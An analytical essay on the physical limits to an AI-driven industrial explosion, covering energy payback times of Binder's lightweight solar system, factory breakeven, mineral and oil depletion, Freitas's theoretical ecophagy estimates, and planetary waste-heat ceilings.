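Storing energy for the night is harder to do without using a lot of energy to make the equipment. The strength of chemical bonds limits how much energy a material can hold, and also largely determines how much energy it takes to make. A battery therefore tends to take several times as much energy to make as it can store, unless its main ingredient takes almost no energy to obtain. Binder uses iron ore. Charging the battery turns the ore into iron, and discharging lets the iron rust. The battery wastes nearly half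 the electricity put into it, compared with 10 to 15% for lithium-ion, but a lithium-ion battery requires about ten times as much material for the same storage.

| Design | Payback at current energy costs | Payback at the Gibbs floor |
|---|---|---|
| Used on the spot, no storage | 1.7 days | 0.4 days |
| Used on the spot, with storage | 4.3 days | 1.2 days |
| Sent 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 4.3 days |
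| Sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |
| Sent 3,000 km, with storage | 28.4 days | 9.9 days |

Over long distances, storage saves energy overall. Without it, the line has to carry the midday peak and stands idle all night, so it needs about 2.5 times as much aluminium as a line that carries the same average power steadily.

The 1,000 km design with storage takes 0.90 MJ to build per watt of average power. Cables, converters and towers account for almost two thirds of that, and the panels for only a sixth. If the film took ten times as much energy as Binder estimates, the payback time would therefore rise only from about 10 days to 26. The plastics in his design would come from fossil carbon. Making them from carbon dioxide and water instead would take at least 28 MJ more per kilogram and add about a day to the payback time.

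Binder reckons that fossil fuels and nuclear power, like solar power, could have energy payback times of days or weeks at the limits of physics, but fossil fuels would run out and heat the climate, and nuclear plants are large and slow to build.

### Adding delays and factories

An energy payback time of 10.4 days allows a growth rate of 35 per year, or a doubling every 7.2 days, if panels start producing power as soon as the energy to make them is spent.

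Materials take time to smelt, shape and install. In Binder's design, the average unit of energy is used 2.4 days before the system produces any power. Much of that delay is the wait for sunrise after panels are laid at sunset. Refining copper and nickel takes a week, but those metals account for only about 4% of the energy. The formula for construction delays in the previous section then gives a growth rate of about 29 per year, or a doubling every 8.7 days.

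Delays matter more when the payback time is short. At the Gibbs floor, with power used on the spot and not stored, delays cut the maximum growth rate from 827 per year to 278 per year.

The larger correction is for the energy used to build the factories. Binder gives each plant a breakeven time, which is how long it must run before the energy used to make its products equals the energy used to build it. An aluminium smelting cell designed to last a year would take 2.6 million MJ to build, and the aluminium it made in that year would take 62 million MJ to produce, so its breakeven time is 16 days.

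In a slow-growing economy, a smelter runs for decades and its own embodied energy hardly counts. In a fast-growing one, most smelters are new and the economy is always building more. Suppose a production step directly adds a time t to the payback time, and its plants have a breakeven time b. If the whole system grows at rate g, the plants must grow at that rate too, which adds a further g × b × t. Adding up all the steps gives a total payback time of

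T₀ + gS,

where T₀ is the payback time with free factories and S is the sum of t × b over every step. Growth can't exceed 1 divided by this total, so the fastest rate satisfies

S g² + T₀ g = 1, or g = (−T₀ + √(T₀² + 4S)) / 2S.

For the 1,000 km design with storage, T₀ is 10.4 days and S is 154 days². Aluminium smelting accounts for 46 of the 154, because it adds almost three days to the payback time and has a breakeven time of 16 days. Making transmission towers accounts for another 29, and making silicon switches for 17. The square root is then 26.9, and g is 16.5/308, or 0.054 a day. That is about 20 a year, or a doubling every 13 days. At that rate, 56% of the energy goes into the power system and 44% into the factories that build it.

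Factories also take time to build. Binder allows two to three weeks for most plants and up to five for the hottest, whose linings crack if they warm up too quickly. Together with the earlier delays, this reduces growth to about 16 a year.

| What the calculation includes | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in the power system | 35 | 7.2 days |
| The same, with supply-chain delays | 29 | 8.7 days |
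| Power system and factories, no delays | 20 | 13 days |
| Power system and factories, with all delays | 16 | 16 days |
| Power system and today's factories, no delays | 7.8 | 32 days |

The last row shows Binder's check on his own plant designs. He priced the system's materials and entered them in the 2017 tables, so that the factories and their suppliers had as much capital as real ones do. This raised the doubling time from 13 to 32 days.

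This is a modest change for such different factories. If T₀ stays the same, it corresponds to an S about 11 times as large. When factories dominate the energy cost, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the square root of S, so even a large error in the plant designs has a moderate effect on the answer.

### How much weight the result can bear

The rule that growth can't exceed 1/T follows from conservation of energy, so no technology can break it. The ten-day payback time is an engineering estimate for one design. A better design could have a shorter payback time, and a working version of this one might have a much longer one. At the Gibbs floor, and if factories took no energy to build, the same design could double in under four days with supply-chain delays included.

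Several parts of the design don't exist yet in the form it needs. Nobody makes tandem perovskite cells at anything like this scale, and Binder assumes 25% efficient modules, close to the 28% reached by the best laboratory cells of this type. The batteries depend on a catalyst that has worked for hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last a year.

Durability matters less while growth is fast. If the fleet doubles every 16 days, panels at least 90 days old make up about 2% of it, so panels that lasted three months would do almost as well as panels that lasted a year. Short-lived panels would become a burden when growth slowed and most of the fleet was old.

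The factories are the least certain part. Claude designed the lightest plant that could do each of the 36 production steps and estimated how long each plant would take to build. Per unit of output, most of the designs for the most important steps need between one sixth as much capital as the nearest present-day industry and about the same amount. The exception is road transport, at one nineteenth, largely because the imagined trucks never stop. The comparison with the 2017 tables shows that heavier plants would not change the result much, but it does not test the building times. The estimate of a few weeks is very optimistic for a plant that makes silicon switches, since East Asian chip plants take more than two years to reach volume production.

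Binder's equations give an energy-limited doubling time of about seven weeks if every plant takes a year to build, with its energy spent evenly over the year, and about three months if every plant takes 28 months. Three months is still four times as fast as the yearly doubling that Binder expects from present methods, so slow construction alone does not make energy the main obstacle again.

These rates also assume that the whole energy supply goes into making more energy. If half of it went to other uses, the doubling time without delays would rise from 13 days to 21.

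The limit looks loose mainly because it covers only one sector. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which need long supply chains and precise manufacturing. With free energy and otherwise present-day methods, his economy would still take five and a half months to double, about ten times as long as the new power system. So energy payback is close to the main constraint on an economy that runs on today's solar panels, but it would stop being one long before anyone perfected the film. Binder's calculation removes an argument against an economy doubling in weeks, but it doesn't show that this is possible.

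### Power used where the sun falls

Binder leaves out nanotechnology, but he considers what it might change. Machines built atom by atom would still need conductors to move power across a continent and chemical bonds to store it overnight. Those account for most of the energy needed to build his system, so a nanotechnological economy that depended on them would still take weeks to double.

Using sunlight on the spot would let ordinary industry do without cables, but it would still need factories, which limits the gain. The simplest local design pays back its energy in 1.7 days but takes 9.2 days to double once Binder counts factories and delays. A machine that could copy itself in place would need no separate factories either, and the main limit would be the thickness of whatever collects the light.

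The two perovskite layers in Binder's film take 0.29 MJ per square metre to make, which the film generates in two hours of average sunlight. The fastest algae double in about the same time, but they can't generate electricity or hold up a large structure. A useful machine would also need more than a light-absorbing layer. Suppose it weighed as much as the film, 100 grams per square metre, and took 133 MJ per kilogram to build. That is the figure for a diamond machine that starts from carbon dioxide and wastes as much heat as Freitas assumed. At 40 watts per square metre, it would generate the energy needed to build it in just under four days, and a machine a tenth as heavy would take about nine hours. Binder concludes that energy requirements alone can't rule out doubling times of several days for a system of this kind.

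## Whether raw materials run out first

A solar film that generates the energy used to make it within days still contains caesium, iodine and tin, and its wiring contains copper. If mines can't supply those elements fast enough, recovering the energy quickly is of little use. Ecophagic machines would have a similar problem, since a forest could contain all the fuel they need but too little sulphur.

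The necessary input that is scarcest relative to need limits growth. Suppose each kilogram of new replicator needs *a* kilograms of some element. If the surroundings supply *s* kilograms of it per second, the population can gain at most *s/a* kilograms per second. If the surroundings hold *S* kilograms altogether, the population can never weigh more than *S/a* kilograms. Freitas notes that a lack of iron limits the growth of plankton in the open ocean.

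The argument that growth stops when a necessary material runs out is weaker for machines than for organisms. An organism can't replace the phosphorus in its DNA, but an engineer can often redesign a machine to avoid a rare element.

### Elements for ecophagic machines

Freitas compared the composition of machine parts that existed only as designs, including a gear and a gas pump, with that of the human body and the Earth's crust. The body stood in for living matter. Dividing an element's share of the machine by its share of whichever source has more of it gives the factor by which a shortage might lengthen the copying time.

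| Element | Share of machine | Share of human body | Share of crust | Copying time longer by up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur | 3.7–8.0% | 0.20% | 0.05% | 41 times |
| Fluorine | 0–0.8% | 0.004% | 0.03% | 26 times |
| Nitrogen | 3.6–25% | 1.3% | 0.005% | 19 times |
| Phosphorus | 0–9.4% | 0.7% | 0.12% | 13 times |
| Carbon | 20–58% | 23% | 0.03% | 3 times |
| Silicon | 4–53% | 0.03% | 28% | 2 times |

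Sulphur is the worst case. A kilogram of the most sulphur-rich design contains 80 grams of it, but a kilogram of tissue contains only 2 grams, so the machines would have to process about 40 kg of tissue for each kilogram of copies. That would increase the copying time from 100 seconds to 68 minutes, and the 109 doublings from one machine to the whole biosphere would take five days instead of three hours. Five days is still much less than the 26 days that wind-blown replicators would need to spread from a single site.

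The factor of 41 assumes that the machine handles all 40 kg as slowly as it would handle food of the ideal composition. A machine that could pick out only the molecules containing sulphur would lose less time.

Sulphur might also limit the machines' total mass. If living matter were the only source, the sulphur would run out when the machines weighed between 2.5% and 5% of the original biomass. But the top half metre of the land, if it had the composition of average crust, would hold enough sulphur for 1.2×10¹⁵ kg of even the most sulphur-rich machines. Rock holds almost no usable energy, so the machines would have to bring fuel to dig the sulphur out.

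Carbon sets a firmer limit, because diamond is carbon. Living matter is about 23% carbon by weight, so Freitas caps the final mass of the machines at 23% of the biomass. Strictly, that cap applies to machines made of nearly pure carbon. The designs in his table are 20% to 58% carbon, so the same supply could make machines weighing 40% to 115% of the original biomass if the other elements came from rock.

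The cap also leaves out carbon that isn't alive. By Freitas's figures, coal deposits contain 9 to 18 times as much carbon as living things, seawater about 35 times, and carbonate rock about 9,000 times. Coal is a fuel, but it is underground. Dissolved carbon dioxide and carbonate rock are not fuels, so machines that used them would need sunlight or another energy source. The 23% cap therefore applies only to replicators that live by eating the biosphere, and others could exceed it.

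Redesign weakens the sulphur limit much more than the carbon limit. Cutting the machine's sulphur content from 8% to 0.2% would match it to that of its food and remove the delay. Freitas describes the designs as primitive and thinks careful choices could avoid most of the problems with phosphorus, nitrogen and fluorine. One of the parts is already 91% carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen by weight. He considers it very difficult, but possible in theory, to build a replicator almost entirely from those four elements.

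A designer could also choose an easier material for the machines to consume. Freitas suggests that the highest near-term risk might come from simple machines that consume one uniform, energy-rich material, such as tyre rubber or the tar in road asphalt. The world's road asphalt weighs about 0.6% as much as all living things, so the limit on the total mass of asphalt-consuming machines would be low, but they could spread along the roads.

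Plants also grow back, so Freitas estimates that ecophagy would have to remove more than 0.4% to 10% of the biomass each year to outpace regrowth. The lower figure is based on the extra carbon forests and oceans have recently been absorbing, and the upper figure is roughly the entire yearly growth of the world's plants. If living things hold only 550 billion tonnes of carbon, half of what he assumed, both percentages double.

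Regrowth could offset the loss of biomass if ecophagy took decades, but would offset little of it if ecophagy were faster. Even if ecophagy took 20 months, regrowth at 10% a year would replace at most a sixth of the original biomass, and less as the plants disappeared.

### Reserves and resources

Industry gets most of its metal from ore, and the amount of ore depends partly on price. Reserves are deposits worth mining at today's prices with today's methods. Resources are all the deposits that might be mined, including some that nobody has found yet.

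*Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), the US Geological Survey's yearly data sheet on the metal, puts world reserves at 980 million tonnes and mine output at 23 million tonnes a year. At that rate, the reserves would last 43 years. But reserves can grow even while mines are using them up, because a higher price makes poorer rock worth mining and gives companies more reason to look for new deposits. Known deposits contain 1.5 billion tonnes, and geologists estimate that undiscovered ones contain another 3.5 billion. The 43-year figure is therefore not the time until copper runs out, though people sometimes mistake it for that.

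Reserve estimates also depend on accounting rules. Flanagan lists 100 million tonnes of reserves for Australia, but only 27 million of those meet the stricter standard that Australian mining companies use.

### How much solar power the elements allow

Binder compared the elements needed for his lightweight solar power system with world supplies. He concluded that caesium and iodine would run short at around 100 terawatts (TW), tin near 1,000 TW, and copper only once panels covered most of the Earth's land. The world now uses about 18 TW, and covering all the land with panels would provide about 6,000 TW. The last column below is reserves divided by the amount needed, assuming all reserves went into solar power.

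| Element | Needed for 1,000 TW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Reserves used up at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 3.1 | 0.19 at most | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 91 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 12 | 6 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 259 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 884 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Iron | 27,500 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |

Neither of the first two shortages looks insurmountable. Caesium is used only in the light-absorbing layer, and Binder expects engineers could find a recipe without it. Seawater holds about 14,000 times as much iodine as the reserves, although extracting one kilogram requires processing some 15,000 tonnes of water.

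Binder's conclusion about copper depends on deposits that nobody has found. Copper reserves alone would run out at 1,100 TW, when panels covered less than a fifth of the land. Known and undiscovered deposits together would last until about 5,700 TW, when panels covered nearly all of the land. Nickel reserves would run out at about half the power that copper reserves allow, though he doesn't list nickel among the problem elements.

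Even after growth stops, a fleet of constant size would have to recycle almost all its metal every year, because the system lasts only a year. At 1,000 TW, replacing a loss of just 3% of the copper each year would take more new copper than all the world's mines now produce.

### Poorer ore

Miners generally take the richest and easiest ore first. Copper ore averaged about 2% copper in 1900 and averages about 0.5% today. Halving the grade doubles the rock that miners must dig up and crush for each tonne of metal. The cost of smelting stays about the same, because the mine first concentrates the ore to a standard grade.

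In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how much more mining capital it would take to produce a tonne of metal if the economy were two, five or ten times its present size.

| Metal | Economy 2 times larger | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium (for heat-resistant magnets) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
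| Iridium (for some hydrogen plants) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

He then puts these costs into the input-output tables. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc take two to three times as much mining capital, and iron and other ores about 1.5 times, the economy's growth rate falls only from 0.79 to 0.77 a year, which lengthens the doubling time by about eight days. The effect is small because mining accounts for only about 4% of the supply chain for investment, and the fastest-growing economy consists largely of steel. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc took 20 times as much mining capital, growth would be 0.75 a year.

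But the estimates stop at a tenfold economy, which an economy that doubled every year would reach in 3.3 years. Copper might run out even sooner. By Binder's figures, people have mined about 800 million tonnes, and nearly all of it is still in use, so adding another economy the size of today's would take another 800 million tonnes. The 5 billion tonnes of known and undiscovered copper would be enough for an economy about seven times the present size, which is less than three doublings away.

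Beyond that point, miners might have to turn to ordinary rock. The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that ore holds copper and other scarce metals in separate mineral grains, which a mill can crush and sort, while ordinary rock holds them as single atoms inside the crystals of common minerals. Getting those atoms out means destroying the rock chemically. For copper, the change probably comes at a grade of about 0.1%. Below that grade, each tonne of metal might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy to extract.

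An economy could avoid this by using less copper. Aluminium can replace it in cables and motors, and makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. An aluminium cable that carries the same current as a copper one is thicker but weighs half as much. Both take about the same energy to make, because aluminium needs about twice as much per kilogram. Motors with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times larger. Raising the voltage also saves metal, because the same power then needs less current. *AI may not be the demand booster copper bulls expect* reports that the chip designer Nvidia proposes 800-volt wiring for data centres, which would let the same wire carry 157% more power.

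Some other elements are harder to replace. Magnets made without rare earths store about a tenth as much energy as the best rare-earth magnets. Rare earths occur together in fixed proportions, so a mine has to process 50 to 100 tonnes of them for each tonne of dysprosium. Gallium comes mainly from zinc and aluminium production, and a higher gallium price gives those industries little reason to expand. An economy might have to build many mines and refineries just to get a few such elements.

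### Why oil is different

Oil is the main exception to Binder's conclusion that depletion would barely slow growth, because it is mostly burned, whereas copper stays in buildings and machines and can be recycled. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil and could extract roughly 1,500 billion more.

Binder estimates that about a third of the oil extracted so far, or 500 billion barrels, went into making the capital that exists today. At that rate, the remaining oil would build three more economies' worth of capital, enough to make the economy four times as large. But people would also burn oil for transport and heating in the meantime, which raises the total to 700 to 1,000 billion barrels for each additional economy's worth of capital. The oil would then run out when the economy was about 2.5 to 3 times its present size. An economy that doubled every year would reach that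 point in about a year and a half.

Running out of oil wouldn't stop growth, because other fuels could replace it. Binder thinks natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times larger. Coal would last far longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate. Running everything on electricity instead would make growth slower, because solar farms, batteries and nuclear plants take more capital than fossil fuels do.

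| Energy supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's cost | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas taking 5 times the capital | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear, at projected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four-hour batteries, at projected 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |

The solar figure is probably too high for an economy that runs around the clock, since four hours of storage won't last through the night. If engineers perfected the lightweight solar system from the previous section, most of this loss of speed would disappear.

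### Opening enough mines

The strongest reason to expect shortages is that mining expands slowly even now, when demand is growing far less quickly than it would in an industrial explosion. According to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026), from the International Energy Agency, demand for the main minerals used in energy technology has grown by nearly 10% a year, yet investment in critical minerals fell by 9% in 2025. From the mines that companies have announced so far, the IEA projects that copper supply in 2035 will be about 25% short of what the world needs. (The previous year's projection was a 30% gap.)

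*Acid test* (2026), a report on the IEA's findings by the trade site Mining.com, gives several reasons. Average copper grades have fallen by 40% since 1991. The capital cost of expanding an existing mine has risen by 65% since 2020. A new mine takes about 17 years to go from discovery to production. Only 5% of the copper deposits found in the past 35 years were found in the last ten years.

An economy that doubled every year would grow about 130,000-fold in 17 years. It couldn't wait that long for new discoveries to become mines, so it would have to start with known deposits. Much of the 17 years goes into exploration, permits and raising money, and AI might shorten some of these steps. Vespignani and Smyth (2024) argue that AI could make mining projects quicker and less risky for investors.

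Once growth was under way, shorter delays would be tolerable. Suppose metals and minerals reached the economy an average of three years after it paid for the mining capital. An economy doubling about once a year would have to pay for its mines when it was about an eighth of the size it would be when the materials arrived. In Binder's tables, this has about the same effect as making mining capital seven or eight times as expensive, and it would lower growth from 0.79 to roughly 0.67 a year.

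The start would be much harder. Doubling the copper in use within a year would take 800 million tonnes, about 35 times what mines now produce annually. A growing industrial sector wouldn't need to double all of it, since much of the world's copper is in houses. But if it needed even a fifth of the 800 million tonnes, mines would have to produce seven times as much as they do today. As with chip plants, starting to build more mines would add little copper until the first of them opened.

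The mismatch is even greater for a solar fleet that doubles every 16 days. Growing from 550 to 1,100 TW would require about 490 million tonnes of copper in those 16 days, more than 20 years of present output. Binder's payback calculation doesn't show that mines could deliver that much copper in time.

### When a shortage limits speed, size or only cost

A shortage limits the speed of growth when enough of a material exists but can't be extracted or delivered fast enough. In February 2026 the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off the route for about half of the world's seaborne sulphur trade, and China later banned exports of sulphuric acid. Mines use the acid to dissolve copper out of some ores, a method that provides over 15% of new copper. *Acid test* reports that some producers had only 30 to 60 days of sulphur or acid left. Copper output was at risk of falling within months, even though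 the Earth had as much copper and sulphur as before. In an automated economy, such a limit would last only until new plants or suppliers filled the gap.

A material shortage limits an economy's size when the material has no substitute and growth keeps adding to the amount in use. If copper mining doubled every year from its present level, it would exhaust today's reserves in about five years. All 5 billion tonnes of known and undiscovered copper, five times as much, would last just over seven. Recycling would help little during such growth. If copper came back as scrap after ten years, it would meet about a thousandth of demand, because the economy would have been about a thousand times smaller when that copper went into use. Recycling matters much more in a slower-growing economy. The IEA estimates that it could reduce the need for new copper mines by 40% by mid-century if countries keep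 their energy and climate pledges.

In most other cases a shortage only raises costs, because there is a poorer source or an acceptable substitute, though the poorer source can be extremely expensive. One objection to Binder's optimism is that extracting today's output of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. The arithmetic for gold makes this plausible. Average rock contains about four parts per billion of gold, so a year's output of roughly 3,300 tonnes would require more than 800 billion tonnes of rock. At $150 a tonne to crush and dissolve the rock, this would cost about as much as the world economy produces in a year.

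An economy could avoid that by using less gold. Much of the world's gold is in jewellery and bars, and electronics need only thin layers of it. The objection would be much more serious for a material that an economy needed in bulk and couldn't replace, but the main bulk metals are among the most common. Even covering all the Earth's land with Binder's solar energy system would take about 164 billion tonnes of iron, and known resources contain at least 260 billion.

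## The planet's heat budget as a ceiling on size

Materials may not be the final limit on an automated economy's growth, since there seems to be enough iron to cover all the Earth's land with solar panels. Waste heat might be, because the Earth can shed more heat only by getting warmer. Ecophagy would release its heat in one burst, which the oceans could partly absorb, but an economy gives off heat for as long as it runs, so the relevant measure is the temperature the planet eventually reaches.

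### From 20 terawatts to a warmer planet

The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 TW, counting all fuels as well as electricity. Spread over the Earth's whole surface, that is 0.04 watts per square metre. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) compares this with the 2.7 watts per square metre from greenhouse gases people have added to the air, which is nearly 70 times as much.

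If energy use were 100 times today's level, waste heat would come to 4 watts per square metre. That is about what doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds, and it would eventually warm the Earth by roughly 3°C. Ending carbon emissions would not prevent this, because nuclear plants give off heat too. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, which would take 230 years at 2% growth a year, 31 years at 15%, and less than seven years if energy use doubled annually.

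The basic physics is simple. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre. If waste heat adds 1% to that, the Earth has to radiate 1% more. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the temperature has to rise by a quarter of 1%, or 0.7°C. With their values filled in, Balbi and Lingam's formula for any amount of waste heat is

ΔT = T₀ [ (1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1 ],

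where Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre and T₀ is today's average temperature, 288 K.

For 4 watts per square metre, Balbi and Lingam's formula gives only 1.2°C of warming. This is less than half the 3°C above because the formula leaves out the extra water vapour in warmer air. Balbi and Lingam acknowledge that it probably understates the warming. They tested it on the 1.2 watts per square metre of heat that the continental United States and western Europe might give off in 2100. The formula gave 0.36°C of warming, while a climate simulation had given about half a degree.

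The oceans delay warming, so a fast-growing economy could commit the Earth to exceeding a temperature limit well before the Earth became that warm. Suppose that waste heat doubled every year and that the top 100 metres of the ocean had to warm along with the air. When the heat reached 4 watts per square metre, the Earth would be only about half a degree warmer, because most of the heat would still be going into the water. The other two and a half degrees would follow even if growth stopped then.

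Concentrated industry would reach a heat limit sooner. If 2,000 TW of industry occupied 1% of the Earth's surface, it would give off about 390 watts per square metre there, more than the average square metre of the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Wind and water would have to carry that heat away, or the industry would have to spread out.

### How much heat is too much

The ceiling depends mainly on how much warming people would accept. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas (1999) put it at about 10¹⁵ watts, 50 times present energy use, and called this a fairly liberal estimate. Climatologists had speculated that twice as much power might melt the polar ice caps. At 3°C for every 4 watts per square metre, 10¹⁵ watts would warm the Earth by about 1.5°C. That much power could continuously run about 10 kg of nanorobots for each of 10 billion people, at 100 kilowatts per person. Freitas thought the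 public might insist on a much lower limit, perhaps 10¹³ watts, about what the world used at the time.

Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, assume that the world economy could keep growing until the Earth was 7°C warmer than before industrialisation. In their better case, greenhouse gases cause 2°C of that warming, which leaves 5°C for waste heat. Energy use could then rise about 400-fold. They calculate that GDP could rise 7,000-fold, which would take until 2464 at 2% growth a year. If greenhouse gases cause 5°C, only 2°C is left for waste heat, and GDP could rise about 1,800-fold.

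The estimated 7,000-fold limit on GDP growth assumes that a trend from 1960 to 2015, when GDP rose 2.8-fold with each doubling of energy use, will continue. Nobody knows whether it will hold for another four centuries. If GDP rose only in proportion to energy use, the limit would be 400-fold. The climate model behind the estimate also leaves out most of the effects that amplify warming, and including them would roughly halve the energy ceiling.

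Balbi and Lingam use two warming thresholds to study when a planet stops being habitable. Warming of 6°C might be enough to cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity, and at 42°C the Earth could start losing its water to space. By their formula, reaching these thresholds would take about 20 and 170 watts of waste heat per square metre, respectively.

The highest limit is the energy use that would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. Nachtrieb and Smith put this at 22,000 times present use, which is too high because their formula starts from about 255 K, the temperature the Earth would have without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the real surface temperature of 288 K gives 11,000 times, or one doubling less.

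But the 67 years they give for 15% growth is too short for AI, which uses only about a quarter of 1% of the world's energy. At that rate, AI's heat would take about 106 years to reach their limit. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit if industry had to move into space, and the article recommends collecting solar energy there as the next step.

| Ceiling | Energy use compared with today | Doublings (years at one doubling a year) | Years at 15% growth | Years at 2% growth |
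|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas's limit | 50 times | 5.6 | 26 | 200 |
| Same heat as doubled carbon dioxide | 100 times | 6.6 | 31 | 230 |
| Hein and Rudelle, better case | 400 times | 8.6 | 40 | 300 |
| Balbi and Lingam, 6°C | 500 times | 9.0 | 41 | 310 |
| Balbi and Lingam, 42°C | 4,300 times | 12.1 | 56 | 420 |
| Nachtrieb and Smith, boiling | 22,000 times | 14.4 | 67 | 500 |

The last ceiling is 440 times as high as the first, but an economy that doubled its energy use every year would go from the first to the last in less than nine years.

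Growth has been slower than early forecasts of this kind assumed. In 1969 the Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko calculated that, at the growth rate of the time, the heat humans produce would rival the energy coming from the Sun in under 200 years. A projection from 1975 assumed 7% growth a year. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) notes that growth has since slowed to around 2%, at which a hundredfold increase takes 230 years instead of 66. The article also looks at ten imagined futures for humanity in 1,000 years. In nine of them, energy use is less than 35 times today's, although most of the nine draw on resources beyond the Earth. These are worked-out scenarios, not forecasts, but they show how a civilisation could last a very long time without reaching the ceiling.

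### Why the source of energy matters

Fossil fuels, fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed stored, so all of it is extra heat. For fusion, the heat becomes a problem long before the fuel runs out. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the deuterium in the oceans would last 250 million years at 100 times present energy use. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, points out that the same heat limit applies to solar power stations in space, which would beam down energy from sunlight that would otherwise have missed the Earth.

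Solar panels on the ground are different, because most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground anyway. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar and wind power thermodynamically safe for this reason. This is only roughly true of solar power, because panels are darker than many of the surfaces they cover.

If a desert site receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre and reflects 30% of it, a panel that reflects only 10% absorbs 40 watts more per square metre than the sand did. At 20% efficiency, the panel also delivers 40 watts of electricity, so it adds about one joule of heat for each joule of electricity. A nuclear plant adds about three. Panels floating on dark water would add almost none, because the water itself reflects less than 10% of sunlight. Balbi and Lingam's formula for solar power gives less extra heat, at most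 30% of the power, because it counts all the sunlight a panel absorbs as useful power.

Area is the other limit on solar power. Covering all the land with panels would provide about 6,000 TW, which is 300 times present energy use and 8.2 doublings away. If the panels reflected 10 percentage points less sunlight than the surfaces they replaced, they would add almost 6 watts of heat per square metre, averaged over the globe. Doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would add less heat than that, so a solar-powered economy would reach the heat limit at about the same time as it ran out of land.

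Hein and Rudelle use a much lower limit of 23 to 114 TW for all renewable energy, based on how much land people might spare from other uses. Without fusion or solar power from space, the economy they model could grow 14-fold at best, which would take until 2151 at 2% a year. But at 40 watts per square metre, 114 TW would take up 2% of the world's land. Their limit is a judgement about what people will tolerate, and an automated economy with plenty of desert to build on might go well past it.

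Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, considers much larger amounts of power in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He estimates that capturing 5 to 10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would provide a million watts per person. For each person, that could run the equivalent of 50,000 human brains, if computers were as efficient as brains, or 10,000 robots that each use as much power as a human body.

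For eight billion people, this comes to 8,000 TW, or 400 times present energy use. If nuclear plants supplied it, they would release at least 16 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, enough to warm the planet by about 12°C in the long run. Shulman acknowledges that with too many nuclear plants, "eventually the oceans would boil". Solar farms producing 40 watts per square metre would need more land than the Earth has. Panels with 50% efficiency, which he considers possible, would need just over half of the Earth's land. He notes that most sunlight falls on the oceans, where floating panels could collect it, though people might prefer to leave the oceans alone. He also suggests that governments might share out the right to release heat, for example by population.

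### Whether the limits are too distant to matter

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) judge it very unlikely that physical limits will prevent AI from causing explosive growth, which they define as growth in world output of at least 30% a year. Humans use only about 0.01% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth, so they see room for the economy to grow 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold even if energy use per worker stays at its present level.

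The planet's heat budget wouldn't stop explosive growth from starting. If energy use rose in step with output, 30% annual growth could continue for about 17.5 years before waste heat reached 4 watts per square metre. By then the economy would be 100 times its present size.

Their other claim, that the limits are too far away to constrain AI-driven growth this century, is weaker. Growth of 30% a year would use up even a 10,000-fold margin in 35 years, and yearly doubling would use it up in 13. They also measure the margin against all the sunlight reaching the Earth, but the heat ceiling is much closer. A 100-fold margin is a hundredth the size of a 10,000-fold one but allows half as many doublings, 6.6 instead of 13.3.

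Elsewhere in the paper, Erdil and Besiroglu allow for only a 100-fold increase, because there isn't enough habitable land to expand cities much further than that. They say this would still permit explosive growth if full automation took 20 years or less. A 100-fold increase over 20 years is 26% a year, slightly below their threshold for explosive growth, so the transition would have to be a little quicker. Heat and land therefore limit how long explosive growth could last on Earth, but neither is a reason to think it couldn't begin.

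### Efficiency and shade

An economy could produce more under the same ceiling by using energy more efficiently. If everything took a tenth as much energy, output could double another 3.3 times, which would take about 115 years at 2% growth but little more than three years at one doubling a year. Pueyo expects superintelligent AI to loosen the limits on energy at first, but warns that faster growth could soon use up the gain. Some industries couldn't improve tenfold, since the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy, though computing probably has much more room to improve.

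Zhu and Zhu hope that AI will make up for its heat by cutting waste elsewhere, for example by planning better routes for cargo ships. This could help while AI is small. But the world uses only 20 TW, so even if AI eliminated all present energy use, it would free up 1% of a 2,000 TW ceiling. Near that ceiling, an AI sector that doubled every year would use up the extra 20 TW in about five days.

Reflecting sunlight would also allow more waste heat. Hein and Rudelle consider mirrors in space that block 2% of the sunlight and weigh about 10 million tonnes. They calculate that, with 5°C of greenhouse warming, the mirrors would let the economy grow three times as large as it otherwise could. The true figure is closer to 2.4, because they include sunlight that the Earth would have reflected anyway. Even a threefold increase would allow only 55 more years of growth at 2% a year, or 19 more months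 if the economy doubled every year.

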